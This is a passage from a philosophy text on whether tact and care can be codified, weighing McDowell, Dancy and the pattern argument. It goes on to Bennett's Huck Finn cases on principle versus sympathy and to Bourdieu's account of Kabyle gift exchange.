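McDowell denies that this is a reason for scepticism. He does not want to undermine teachers' confidence that the pupil will write 1002. He denies only that this confidence rests on a psychological mechanism, hidden in the pupil, that produces the right answers. He explains what it does rest on by quoting the American philosopher Stanley Cavell, who held that people share a sense of what is similar to what else, what counts as a rebuke and what counts as forgiveness.

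This argument applies to arithmetic as much as to tact, so it can't show that tact is harder to codify. If "without further judgement" meant without relying on any shared understanding of words, nothing would be codifiable, not even "add 2". It is more useful to call something codifiable when applying its rules takes only the judgement that practically everyone shares. By that standard, addition is codifiable, but tact may not be. McDowell grants in a note that mathematics has no hard cases, meaning disagreements that argument cannot resolve, and that this is a significant fact about mathematics.

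Wittgenstein's argument answers one objection to the idea that tact can't be codified, namely that a host who follows no formula cannot respond consistently from one dinner to the next. If even a pupil who adds 2 to 1000 and writes 1002 relies on a shared sense of what counts as doing the same thing, the host's reliance on that sense does not make his behaviour arbitrary.

### McDowell on kindness

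McDowell's own example of a virtue is kindness, which he describes as a reliable sensitivity to what situations require. A kind person need not have the word "kind". He may think of his actions only as "the thing to do", while a more articulate observer sorts them under different virtues. So the host could have been fully kind without being able to say "I value kindness."

On McDowell's view, kindness is also more than being gentle with people's feelings. Sometimes an act will upset one person and is still right, because someone else has a right to it. A fully kind person has to notice this, and therefore needs the sensitivity that people call fairness. McDowell concludes that nobody can fully have one virtue without having them all. His case against a code can be set out in three steps:

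1. If a mature moral outlook were codifiable, someone could write rules whose mechanical application would never strike the person who holds the outlook as wrong.
2. However carefully anyone drafts the rules, cases will turn up in which their mechanical application does strike that person as wrong, and not because he has changed his mind.
3. So a mature moral outlook is not codifiable.

McDowell's argument depends on the claim that cases where the rules fail will always turn up, which he does not prove. He says the claim should seem plausible to anyone without a prejudice in favour of rules, and he cites Aristotle's remark that the best generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part. Someone writing the rules could add an exception after every failure and hope to finish one day. McDowell replies in a note that a general formula will contain terms that raise hard cases of their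 own. For example, "Be kind unless it would be unfair" may well be correct, but a reader still has to judge what is unfair.

McDowell also raises the more specific problem of which concern should come first. Suppose someone misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. His concern for her and his knowledge that she is in trouble explain what he did, but they would also explain why a man went to her while believing he ought to be elsewhere. To understand the virtuous man, an observer must also see why her trouble stood out for him above everything else he knew about that evening. McDowell calls this the perception of salience. At the host's table, the silence stood out even though another guest had not finished a story and the food was going cold. A code would need to rank such facts in advance for every situation that might arise.

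The argument is strongest for McDowell's demanding kind of virtue, which produces only right conduct. If kindness means only giving some weight to other people's feelings, a rule is more likely to capture it. The rule "That a remark will hurt someone is a reason against making it" might hold in nearly every case. But a person at a dinner has to decide what to do in light of all the reasons, and this rule doesn't settle that decision.

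McDowell thinks virtue can be taught even though it can't be codified. A pupil is shown or told what to do in a few cases, with some discussion of why, and then goes on to new ones. McDowell finds this remarkable, but thinks it would be more remarkable if it depended on a hidden formula, because the pupil would have to guess the formula from the same few cases. Teachers' generalisations will be approximate, and their examples will end with an "and so on" that relies on the pupil having caught on.

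### Dancy on reasons that change sides

The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends moral particularism. Its strongest defensible version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, is that moral thought does not depend on a supply of principles, even if a few true ones exist. Principles can be absolute or contributory. An absolute principle makes every act of a certain type wrong overall, or right overall. Under a contributory principle, a feature always counts against an act, or always for it, but something else may outweigh it.

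Dancy argues that morality does not need principles of either kind. He starts from what he calls the holism of reasons, the view that a feature that counts for an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. Principles of both kinds need features that have the same force in every case. Dancy concludes that morality can do without them unless moral reasons work quite differently from other reasons, and he sees no grounds for thinking they do.

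In one of his examples of holism, the fact that something looks red is normally a reason to believe it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. In another, the fact that an act is illegal usually counts against it, but can count in its favour for someone protesting against a law that meddles in private life. At the host's table, one guest's silence was a reason to change the subject, but a month later the silence of the man whose father had died was a reason to stay on it.

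A codifier can reply that the word "silence" covered two different features. The woman was uncomfortable and the man wanted to talk, and perhaps discomfort with a subject always counts in favour of leaving it. Even that is doubtful. If a guest makes a cruel joke and is uncomfortable when the others object, his discomfort could be a reason to let them continue. But some features are much harder to reverse. It is difficult to imagine a case where an animal's suffering counts in favour of causing it. Dancy can accept this, because he allows that some reasons may be invariant.

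A more serious problem is that rules could still cover reasons that count for something in one case and against it in another. "If it looks red, believe that it is red, unless you have taken the drug, in which case believe that it is blue" is a good rule that includes the reversal. To show that no code is possible, Dancy would also need to show that the list of reversing conditions is endless. That claim is close to McDowell's unproved claim about new cases, and Dancy's examples likewise make it plausible without proving it.

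Dancy thinks an experienced moral judge knows a range of differences that a feature can make, rather than a set of principles. He compares this to knowing the word "and". It joins two facts in many sentences, but it does something else in "two and two make four", and something else again when a parent finds a child downstairs at midnight and begins, "And what do you think you are doing?" English speakers can handle all these uses without a core meaning that covers them.

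A review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his claim that people can rely on each other to do what is right without principles. The reviewer imagines a particularist called Patty, who is predictable because she reliably assesses the reasons in each case. But to predict what she will do, people would need to be able to assess the reasons themselves, as well as know that she is reliable.

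### The pattern argument

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith wrote the strongest reply to particularism, *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They begin with the way plain facts lead people to moral judgements. Someone hears that a man broke a promise and thinks he acted wrongly, then hears that he did it to save a life and thinks he acted rightly, then hears that many more people died as a result and returns to the first verdict. Their argument, as Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, presents it, goes roughly like this:

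1. People learn a moral word from a finite number of examples and then apply it correctly to new cases.
2. The best explanation is that the cases have something in common, at the level of plain non-moral fact, which learners latch on to.
3. So a pattern unites the cases, though it may be enormously complex.
4. A statement of that pattern would link plain facts to moral verdicts, so morality is codifiable in principle.

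The pattern need not be one property that every case has. Wittgenstein pointed out that games have no single feature in common, only overlapping similarities. Jackson, Pettit and Smith answer that every game may still have at least one feature from a certain list, which they count as a pattern. They also argue that words apply because of how things are. If there were no pattern in the plain facts about right actions, they say, it would be incredible that people call them all "right" so consistently. People expect moral differences to have some factual basis, which is why a person who objects to contraception as unnatural has to explain why he doesn't object to spectacles.

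Tsu collects several replies. Nobody has produced the pattern for even a simple word such as "game", and the pattern would have to be so complex that its defenders need to explain how people learn it. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people identify a robin as a bird faster than they do a penguin, which suggests that they learn what typical birds are like rather than a feature that all birds share. The word "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemistry. McDowell holds that what unites the cases may lie in the people who respond to them.

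These replies count against there being a feature common to all cases, but less clearly against there being any pattern. Closeness to a typical bird is a pattern, and so is a regular human response. The claim that finite learning requires some regularity therefore seems right. The weaker step is the inference that the pattern can be stated in a usable form.

Suppose that thirty yes-or-no features of a dinner affect whether the host should change the subject, such as whether the quiet guest is still eating, whether she knows the speaker and whether anyone has mentioned money. These features can combine in 2³⁰ ways, a little over a billion. If each feature always counted in the same direction and with the same strength, thirty numbers would describe the whole pattern. But if Dancy is right that features alter each other's force, each pair may also need a number, which adds 435, and each group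 of three may need one, which adds another 4,060. The host could be completely consistent even though a full statement of his pattern took 4,525 numbers, more than anyone could consult during dinner.

No one could learn those numbers one at a time from a few dozen dinners, either. But a learner can remember the dinners and treat each new one like the old ones it most resembles. How well she does depends on how close her sense of resemblance is to the host's. McDowell's appeal to a shared sense of similarity applies here, and it is compatible with most of what Jackson, Pettit and Smith claim. The pattern is real, and people with the right sensibility can learn it from examples, but it can't be stated briefly.

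Jackson, Pettit and Smith could answer that a statement with 4,525 numbers is still a statement, and that they set out to show only "codifiable in principle." That is fair, but the list covers only features that someone has thought of. When guests began to bring phones to the table, a silence could mean that someone had just read bad news on one, a possibility the old list did not include.

### The host's tact in four forms

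Suppose now that the host tries to explain to two readers, in writing, what he does. One is an old friend who gives similar dinners. The other is a visitor from a place where guests show respect by eating in silence.

He starts with a rule: "When a guest goes quiet, change the subject." The friend can use this as a reminder and easily ignore it when a guest is just chewing. The visitor learns that silence at this table can be a sign of trouble, which he would not have guessed. But if he follows the rule, he will interrupt contented listeners all evening and steer the bereaved man away from the one thing he wants to talk about.

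So the host adds exceptions for a guest who is content, a guest who wants to pursue the subject, and a guest who has been insulted, in which case the visitor should speak up. The last exception may teach the friend something if she has always smoothed over insults out of habit, since a written rule can correct a practice as well as record it. But to apply the first exception, the visitor has to tell a contented silence from an unhappy one, which he can't do. The host could give him outward signs instead, such as "unless she is smiling", but embarrassed people smile too. Such signs make the rule easier to apply but lead to more mistakes.

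Next the host tries a rich description, "Be tactful." This guides the friend better than the rule and its exceptions together. It covers the bereaved man without mentioning him, and it shows her that the aim is to put people at ease without making them feel watched. It would also have guided the host's brother better than "be kind", since a tactful person does not ask a guest across the whole table whether she is all right.

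The visitor gets much less from it. Tsu describes an elderly Chinese man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. Chinese people would recognise this as filial piety, but a foreigner might watch several such performances, notice everything they have in common, and still not understand why the word applies. The visitor is slightly better off than this foreigner if his own language has a word for sparing people embarrassment, because he can start from that word.

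In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen argues that plain descriptions can't fully capture words for what people value, for general reasons that aren't specific to evaluation. If so, the lack of a plain definition for "tactful" is not evidence that care is harder to put into words than other things are.

Finally, the host describes two evenings that went well, one with a woman he drew out by talking about gardens and one with the bereaved man, and then the evening when he missed an insult. The friend understands the point and could say what to do on a fourth. The visitor, like Wittgenstein's pupil, can't tell which pattern is meant, because three evenings fit too many. He might conclude that one should talk to women about gardens and to men about hospitals. More evenings would rule that out, and he would learn faster with someone beside him to correct his mistakes. If he kept at it long enough,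 he would come to share the practice.

He might manage this without much explanation. *Rules* points out that young chimpanzees, wolves and baboons learn to live in a complex social order without having a language. This shows that animals can learn an order without stating it, but an observer with a language might still be able to state it for them.

### Which claim the arguments support

The arguments give good reason to think tact can't be codified, if a code must be short enough to consult and plain enough for someone who doesn't already have the skill. They don't rule out an enormous code written in purely factual terms, but such a code would be little help during actual social situations and might fail in new ones.

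These arguments give no good reason to think that tact cannot be put into words. Ryle allowed that the reasons for a skilled performance can always be stated in principle, and McDowell observes that a well-chosen description will sometimes bring a person to see a case differently. He thinks such descriptions appeal to reason even though they cannot compel agreement as a proof does. How much they convey depends on the hearer. The friend learned nearly everything from "Be tactful" and the visitor learned hardly anything, so it makes little sense to ask whether tact can be put into words without specifying the hearer.

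None of the arguments shows that tact is unlearnable, and most of them assume that people do learn skills like it. Ryle contrasts training with drill, McDowell asks how a pupil can go on to new cases from so few instances, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith build their case on the fact that people manage to do this. If the host wants his brother to take over for more than one evening, a page of values will help, but inviting his brother to the next few dinners and talking them over afterwards would help more.

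## Arguments over which should prevail when care and stated values conflict

If the host's brother attended enough dinners to respond exactly as the host does, he would pick up the host's mistakes too. So even if people could perfectly pass on what they care about, they would still have to decide whether to follow that or their stated values when the two conflict.

Whether stated values ought to match what a person cares about depends partly on the purpose of the statement. An impatient father who says "I value patience" is wrong if he means to describe how he behaves, but if he is resolving to be patient, he should change his behaviour rather than the statement. The question is harder when someone sincerely holds a principle, feels or acts contrary to it, and cannot tell which is mistaken.

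### Huck Finn, Himmler and Edwards

In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, Bennett (1974) compared three people whose principles he thought bad. He asked how their principles related to their sympathy, by which he meant every kind of fellow-feeling, including pity and a reluctance to cause harm.

Huck, the narrator of Mark Twain's novel, is a white boy from slave-owning Missouri. He is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. As they near the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience begins to trouble him. He grew up believing that slaves are property, so he thinks he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never harmed him. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Jim calls after him that Huck is the best friend he has ever had, and Huck feels sick. When two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is black or white,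 Huck tries to tell the truth, can't get the words out, and says the man is white. He concludes that he is too weak to do right.

Bennett points out that Huck has arguments for giving Jim up but only a feeling in favor of protecting him. If someone had asked Huck for his values that day, he would have said, sincerely, that Jim ought to go back.

Heinrich Himmler commanded the SS and the Nazi concentration camps, and organised the murder of millions of people. In a speech to SS generals, he praised them for remaining "decent fellows" after seeing hundreds of corpses lying together. He acknowledged pity but considered it a duty to act against it. He also suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his doctor attributed to a divided mind. Bennett concludes that Himmler had a morality, though a wicked one, and that it overrode his sympathy.

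The third case is Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American theologian. He preached that sinners deserve eternal torment and that the saved will watch it without pity, because pity would be out of place. Bennett finds little sign that this troubled him. Edwards is the most useful of the three for asking whether stated values should match care, because his principles and feelings apparently agreed. People can make the two agree by deadening their feelings, so agreement alone doesn't show that either is sound.

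Bennett does not think either side should always prevail. A mother whose sick child clings to her in terror should still hand him to the doctor. Principles also help people behave decently when they are angry or depressed and feel little sympathy for anyone. But people can revise a principle when they see what it leads to. Bennett's example is the English poet Wilfred Owen. The First World War changed Owen from an enthusiastic soldier into a virtual pacifist. After describing a man choking in a gas attack, he called it a lie that dying for one's country is sweet and fitting. Bennett still refuses to give his own sympathies "a blank cheque". He thinks it was right to fight for the Allies in the Second World War, and that a soldier horrified by particular incidents should not have let them turn him against the war.

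Bennett's readers already know that slavery and genocide are wrong, so they can judge his cases more easily than their own. He admits that people cannot coherently call their own principles bad while still holding them. They can only suspect that some are mistaken and stay open to correction. Huck felt sick at the thought of doing what he believed was his duty, and apparently Himmler did too. Both considered the feeling a weakness, and neither could have told from the feeling alone whether to trust it.

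### Whether Huck deserves credit

Bennett sees Huck's act as a failure of will that led him to do the right thing. Teichman (1975), in *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn*, notes that on this view a triumph of sympathy over morality, however welcome, is also a triumph of irrationality over reason. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly thinks Huck deserves more credit than Bennett's view gives him.

Arpaly's *Moral Worth* (2002) discusses Kant's grocer, who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business. He does the right thing but deserves no moral praise, because his reason has nothing to do with what makes fair prices right. Arpaly proposes that people deserve praise for a right action if they did it for the reasons that make it right, and more praise the deeper their concern for those reasons. On her view, they do not have to believe that the action is right.

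Believing that an act is right is also not enough to earn credit for it. Arpaly imagines Ron, an extremist who thinks that killing is wrong only when the victim is Jewish. He would like to kill Tamara, but he doesn't because she is Jewish and he wants to do what is right. Ron follows his conscience and is right not to kill her, yet he deserves no credit, because her being Jewish is not what makes killing her wrong.

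Arpaly reads Huck as the reverse of Ron. During their journey, Huck keeps noticing, without ever thinking it through, that Jim is a person much like himself. At one point he finds himself apologising to Jim, which would make no sense if he saw Jim as less than human. Huck can't betray Jim largely because he has come to see him as a person, and Jim's being a person is what makes the betrayal wrong. Arpaly contrasts Huck with people who state liberal views but cross the road when someone of another race approaches.

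This reading works only if a person can care deeply about something without endorsing it. Arpaly thinks this is common, as when a woman loves a man she believes she should not love. But one surge of feeling is not deep concern. Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, had attacks of compassion for the regime's victims, which he regarded as weakness and suppressed fairly easily. Arpaly imagines that he once gave in, at the end of a tiring day, and let a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. She thinks he would deserve almost no credit, whereas Huck did not need to be tired to help Jim. By the same measure, Himmler's nausea would be little evidence of deep concern, because it never stopped him.

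Other philosophers think that praise requires more. Sliwa (2016), in *Moral worth and moral knowledge*, holds that a morally worthy action must come from both a concern to do what is right and the knowledge that the action is right. Huck lacked that knowledge. James Montmarquet also denied that Huck's act was praiseworthy, because Huck did not believe that he should help Jim. Craig Taylor (2012), in *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy*, replies that many everyday moral responses to other people do not depend on such beliefs. The host's change of subject seems to be one of these responses, and few people would deny him credit because he had not formed a view about his duty.

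In a later paper, also called *Moral Worth*, Arpaly gives a test for telling the two kinds of concern apart. Diana wants to do whatever is right. Deirdre cares about the things that make actions right, such as people's wellbeing and their freedom to run their own lives. Both behave well. Then a clever teacher convinces them that morality requires something they have so far rightly refused to do. Diana starts doing it, and Deirdre still refuses.

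Deirdre looks like the safer person to know only because the teacher in the story is wrong. Suppose instead that an abolitionist persuades two slave owners that slavery is wrong. One wants to do whatever is right, so he frees the people he holds. The other goes by what he already cares about, his family's comfort, and frees nobody. Going by what he already cares about protects a person against bad arguments, but it may also lead him to resist good ones.

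### What a person cannot bring himself to do

Even if Huck deserves praise, his feeling may not have given him a reason to help Jim. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, denies that wanting something is by itself a reason to do it. In his view, a person who has a desire must still decide whether to accept it as his own or disown it. Frankfurt imagines suddenly having a desire to kill a son he loves. He thinks this desire gives him no reason at all to act on it, because it horrifies him and he gives it no place among his goals. Some philosophers would say instead that he has a weak reason, which stronger reasons outweigh.

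People usually accept a desire without effort and seldom notice doing so. Frankfurt's view is therefore more compatible with pre-reflective care than it first appears. The host can accept his concern for his guests as his own without ever examining it.

Frankfurt holds that reason gets its practical authority from love, which he regards as a matter of the will. In a passage Szabat quotes, he writes that what a person cares about is "far more germane to the character of his will" than his decisions, which show only what he intends his will to be. In one of Frankfurt's examples, a mother concludes after careful thought that she should give up her child for adoption. When the moment comes, she finds she can't go through with it, though she has not changed her mind about the arguments.

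Frankfurt calls this volitional necessity. It differs from addiction, in which a desire overpowers a person who is fighting it. The mother cares about her child too much to be able to give her up, and she has no wish to care less. She has learned that her decision did not represent what she cares about most, but she has not learned whether adoption would have been better for the child.

Huck is harder to classify. On the raft he despises his own reluctance, which suggests that a feeling he disowned overpowered him. Later in the novel he writes a letter telling Miss Watson where Jim is, tears it up, and accepts that he will go to hell for it. He still believes that helping Jim is wrong, but he is now fully committed to doing it. A person can therefore accept a concern as his own, in Frankfurt's sense, even when it conflicts with his stated morality.

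On Frankfurt's account, reflection can do little to correct what someone cares about most deeply. He grants that something can be important to people who have never heard of it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of background radiation, which on Frankfurt's view is important to such people only because of its relation to something they do care about. A person can therefore learn from facts that he was wrong about what serves his concerns. But if Himmler had felt no revulsion and had cared wholeheartedly about his cause, Frankfurt would have trouble explaining why Himmler had any reason to stop.

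### When a principle spoils the motive

A person whose principle is correct may still do harm by acting on it. Stocker's *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories* (1976) argued that modern ethical theories separate what people value from what moves them. In his best-known example, a bored hospital patient thanks a friend for visiting. The friend explains that he came out of duty, or because he could think of nobody who needed cheering up more. The patient first takes this for modesty, then realises that the friend means it. According to the Australian Academy of the Humanities' obituary of Stocker, he thought a visit made from such a motive could not be an act of friendship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friendship* (2005) describes friends as concerned for each other's welfare for the other's own sake, whereas the visitor's explanation would have applied equally well to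 a stranger.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams made a related point in *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976). A man can rescue only one of two people in danger, and one of them is his wife. A philosopher might justify saving her by the principle that a man may save his wife in such situations. Williams replied that a husband moved by that principle would have "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped he would think only that it was she who was in danger.

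People can also become attached to the idea of being good. Arpaly cites Flaubert's Madame Bovary, who takes up sewing clothes for the poor after an affair ends and loses interest in charity when the next lover comes along.

The American philosopher Peter Railton replied to such worries in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). He described a man called Juan who does a great deal for his wife. When asked why, Juan says that he loves her. He also believes that marriages like theirs make the world better, and he would try to live differently if he came to think his way of life indefensible. His principle limits what he does but is not his motive for doing it.

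Railton's distinction answers most of Stocker's and Williams's objections to principles. The patient would have no complaint against a friend who came out of affection and would have stayed away only if visiting were wrong. Duty is also useful as a reserve motive when the friend is too tired to feel much affection but comes anyway. But if Railton is right, a person's stated principles can be sincere and well founded and still explain little about why he acts on an ordinary day. It would be a mistake, for example, to think that Juan cooks his wife's dinner because of his view about marriages.

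### Taylor on putting a feeling into words

Charles Taylor, a Canadian philosopher, gave words a larger role in what people care about. In *What Is Human Agency?* (1977), he distinguished two ways of judging one's own desires. In weak evaluation, a person asks only which of two things he wants more, such as a swim or lunch. If he can have both, the conflict is over. In strong evaluation, he judges the desires themselves as worthy or unworthy. A man tempted to keep quiet while his manager bullies a colleague thinks that keeping quiet would be cowardly, however much he wants to. He cannot resolve this conflict by finding time for both options.

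Strong evaluation requires words such as "cowardly", which have meaning only in contrast with other words. People start with a largely inarticulate sense of what is important and look for words that are faithful to it. Taylor held that this sense, unlike a table, changes as a person describes it.

A woman is uneasy whenever she visits her mother and calls the feeling boredom. Later she decides that it is guilt. She starts to visit more often, and the unease becomes sharper and easier to understand. "Guilt" describes her earlier feeling more accurately than "boredom" if it also explains other things she was already doing, such as avoiding her mother's calls after a holiday. But it does not describe that feeling exactly, because she did not yet feel it as guilt.

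Once a person has called a feeling guilt, she is likely to feel guilty, so her guilt is weaker evidence for the word than it seems. In some experiments, people who state their reasons go on to choose differently. On Taylor's view, this change could either clarify or distort what they care about.

Huck's case shows how much the available words matter. He can describe his reluctance to turn Jim in only as weakness, so he decides that he is no good at morality and gives it up. Bennett remarks that it never occurs to Huck that nobody can own a person, and that therefore nobody can steal one. With that thought, Huck could have described his reluctance as a sense of justice and changed his principle.

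### Korsgaard on surviving reflection

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that reflection should decide whether a person acts on an impulse. She holds that people, unlike other animals, can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. They cannot settle this by how strong the impulse is, since the question is whether to give in to it. In her view, a person has a reason to act on an impulse only if she can endorse doing so when she reflects.

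Korsgaard says people decide what to endorse by appealing to their practical identities, the descriptions under which they value themselves, such as mother, friend or citizen. If someone could no longer see herself as a friend after breaking a confidence, she has an obligation to keep it. People can shed most of these identities, but Korsgaard thinks they cannot shed their identity as human beings, who need some conception of themselves to act at all. She argues that anyone who values her own humanity must value everyone else's. Many philosophers dispute that last step, since a person might value only her own humanity without contradicting herself.

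Korsgaard agrees with Frankfurt that a desire presents a person with a problem. Frankfurt thinks people resolve it by what they wholeheartedly care about, while Korsgaard thinks they resolve it by a principle they can endorse. If her argument works, it rules out Himmler's actions, however wholehearted he was, because his victims were human. It would also show that Huck had good reason to help Jim, even though he didn't find it.

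Korsgaard can say that Huck stopped reflecting too early, because he asked whether he was being fair to Miss Watson but never asked whether anyone could rightly own Jim. That seems correct, but it is not much help to a person in Huck's position. He can reflect as hard as he is able from bad assumptions, firmly reject the one good impulse he has, and see no sign that he stopped too soon.

### Partial sympathy and trained feeling

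Huck's sympathy is also less reliable than Bennett suggests. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, points to the end of the novel, where Jim is a prisoner in a cabin. Huck could easily free him, but goes along with his friend Tom Sawyer, who spends three weeks staging an elaborate escape like those in adventure stories. They fill the cabin with rats, snakes and spiders, and hide a piece of brass candlestick in Jim's food. When it damages Jim's teeth, Huck remarks that nothing could have worked better.

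Even on the raft, Huck's sympathy is selective. When Jim says he will free his children, by stealing them if necessary, Huck feels sorry for their owner, whom he has never met, and feels nothing for the children. Clarke concludes that sympathy cannot reliably check a person's principles when those principles have already shaped it. Huck eventually explains Jim's generosity by deciding that Jim is "white inside", which makes an exception for Jim and leaves the rest of Huck's racism in place.

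Clarke also raises a difficulty for Arpaly. One would expect Huck to lie to the men hunting runaways whether he had come to see Jim as a full person or had only come to feel that Jim deserved somewhat better treatment than other slaves. Arpaly would praise him only in the first case, and the lie alone does not show which is true.

Clarke's remedy is conscious moral deliberation, which Huck gives up after the episode with the canoe. Abolitionists were working across the river from Huck's home town, and he could have asked them why they thought slavery was wrong. But Huck also set off in the canoe because he had deliberated. Clarke accepts that deliberation guarantees nothing, and claims only that people who avoid it have almost no chance of discovering their mistaken assumptions.

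One novel can't show how often sympathy goes wrong. Clarke cites work by Paul Bloom and Jesse Prinz, who argue that prejudice and parochial habits shape ordinary empathy. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu held that trained dispositions also reflect social rank, so a host may feel most at ease with guests of his own class and mistake that ease for good judgement about people.

Railton's later work suggests that such feelings deserve trust when they come from experience. In *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014), he argues that feelings are often learned. People and other animals form expectations about benefits, drawbacks and risks, and revise them when events turn out differently. A practised person's unease can therefore reflect a great deal of experience that she couldn't list.

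A simple formula that psychologists use for this kind of learning shows both the strength and the limit of Railton's reply. A person's new expectation, V′, is the old one, V, plus a fraction, a, of the difference between what happened, r, and what she expected:

V′ = V + a(r − V)

Suppose a host expects questions about work to please his guests. His expectation, V, is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and his learning rate, a, is 0.2. If a guest plainly dislikes the question, the outcome, r, is 0, and V falls to 0.64. After five such guests V is about 0.26, and he hesitates to ask, though he hasn't yet put any rule into words. But suppose he always directs serious questions to the men, and the women smile politely. He gets the pleasant evening he expected, so the difference between r and V is zero and he learns nothing.

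Feelings trained in this way are only as good as the experience that trained them. Huck had spent weeks with Jim, who could surprise him, but no time with Jim's children. That may be why he cares about Jim but thinks of the children as someone's property. Lack of experience does not explain his behaviour at the cabin, because by then he had known Jim for a long time. There he seems to have followed Tom, whose upbringing he admired.

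### Correcting principles and feelings together

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls described a method for resolving conflicts between principles and particular judgements, in which people may revise either. They start from considered judgements, which they make with confidence when they are calm and have nothing to gain, and look for principles that would explain them. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, they revise whichever they have less reason to keep, and they repeat this until the two agree. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. A new case can later lead them to revise any part of it.

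Rawls's starting rules would have excluded Huck's sick feeling in the canoe from his considered judgements, because he was upset when he had it, but would have included his calm belief that slaves are property. Another problem is that Edwards may already have had an equilibrium in which his principles, judgements and feelings all agreed that the damned deserve no pity. Rawls partly addressed this by distinguishing a narrow equilibrium, which tidies up what someone already believes, from a wide one, which also takes in rival moral views and the arguments for them. To reach a wide equilibrium, Huck would have had to consider the abolitionists' arguments. Rawls left open whether people who start from different judgements would reach the same wide equilibrium.

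The British sociologist Andrew Sayer gives feelings more weight as evidence. In *Care and our relation to the world of concern* (2015), he argues that values are about things in the world and that people can change them when they learn more. A doctor who tells a patient that his blood pressure is bad is making a value judgement, and she may also be right. A social worker who says that a child is suffering abuse is making a claim about the child, and she could be mistaken.

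In *Why Things Matter to People* (2011), Sayer compares values to sediment that builds up from many particular valuations and then influences later ones. He sees rules as rough guides that people have to adjust to the person in front of them. He adds that a carer who is too self-conscious may do the work worse, so it is usually better to question a response before or after acting on it.

Sayer's account works best where people agree about what harms someone. They agree that hunger and terror do, but they disagree about whether a strict upbringing harms a child, and each side's feelings about it will partly come from the values in dispute.

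Suppose the host lets an insult pass one evening and then announces that he will never again invite anyone who insults a guest. Some months later his oldest friend, Peter, whose wife has just left him, gets drunk and mocks the accent of a newer guest, Ruth. A week later the host is writing invitations and can't bring himself to leave Peter out.

The host waits until he is calm, as Rawls advises, but he doesn't dismiss his reluctance to leave Peter out. He asks what he is responding to. Peter is miserable, and losing his friends' company would make things worse. To see how much of the reluctance is due to that, the host imagines changing the details. If a stranger in equal misery had mocked Ruth, the host would feel some pity but still leave him out. If Ruth were the old friend and Peter the newcomer, the host would leave Peter out without hesitating. A good part of his reluctance is therefore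 loyalty to Peter, which is a decent motive but gives Ruth no reason to put up with him.

Then he considers why he adopted the principle. He wanted his guests to be able to come to dinner without dreading it, and a permanent ban may be more than that requires if the offender is sorry. But he doesn't know how Ruth feels. He has seen Peter twice that week and hasn't spoken to her. When he rings her, she admits she had been inventing an excuse to miss the next dinner. After the call he is as sorry for Peter as before, but no longer wants him at that dinner. He invites Ruth, takes Peter out to supper alone and tells him to apologise. He also rewrites his rule so that anyone who insults a guest can come back once that guest is happy to have him.

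The host has changed both his principle and his feeling. His new rule describes what he cares about better than the old one did. His brother could follow it, but would still have to judge whether Ruth meant it when she said she was happy to have Peter back. If the host had not phoned Ruth, he could have settled on a consistent outlook in which old friends get a second chance, and she would have stopped coming. Korsgaard might have told him to ask whether he could endorse that exception in Ruth's place. The question might have prompted him to phone her sooner, but he could not have worked out by himself that she was already making up excuses.

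## Field studies of skilled and caring practice

The host and his guests are fictional, so they can clarify an argument but can't show how people behave. Anthropologists, sociologists and psychologists have watched people at work and at home and asked them to explain what they were doing. People usually left something out, for different reasons. A villager may not mention a rule because doing so would be rude. An engineer may leave out a step because he doesn't know it matters, and a nurse may be unable to say what she noticed. Researchers can recover some of what is missing by asking better questions.

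### Gifts and honour in Kabylia

Pierre Bourdieu did fieldwork among the Kabyles, a Berber people of northern Algeria, during the Algerian war of independence. The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss had explained gift exchange by a law of reciprocity, under which people must give, accept and give in return. In *Outline of a Theory of Practice*, Bourdieu (1977) agrees that an observer will see this pattern but objects that the law leaves out timing. A return gift must come after a delay and differ from the original. Handing back an identical object at once amounts to refusing the gift, and repaying too eagerly implies that the giver only wanted to create a debt. Waiting too long is taken as contempt.

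Timing matters just as much in a marriage proposal. A father who means to refuse his daughter's suitor should say so quickly, or he will seem to be taking advantage of the young man. If he means to accept, he can take as long as he likes.

Bourdieu thinks the delay between a gift and its return lets both sides treat each gift as free, although they know that a return is due. Kabyle families send each other a dish of couscous when a baby cuts its first tooth, and the dish comes back with a little corn or some chickpeas in it "for good luck". If a neighbour took the couscous and announced that she now owed a dish of equal value, she would be stating the rule correctly, but she would turn the gift into a loan. So the rule describes the practice well, but saying it aloud during the exchange changes the practice. The rule is also poor guidance, because "late and different" doesn't specify how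 late the return should be.

Bourdieu calls the shared pretence "misrecognition". This part of his account is hard to test, because if a Kabyle man insisted that he gave out of affection, Bourdieu could treat his claim as more misrecognition. But the man might be telling the truth, since a person can give out of affection even where custom expects a return.

Practical sense is Bourdieu's term for the trained feel for what to do, and when, in a social situation. A man of honour who ignores an insult from an inferior may be showing contempt or hiding fear. Because the two look almost the same, he has to make it clear that he is showing contempt, a skill he could not learn from an etiquette book.

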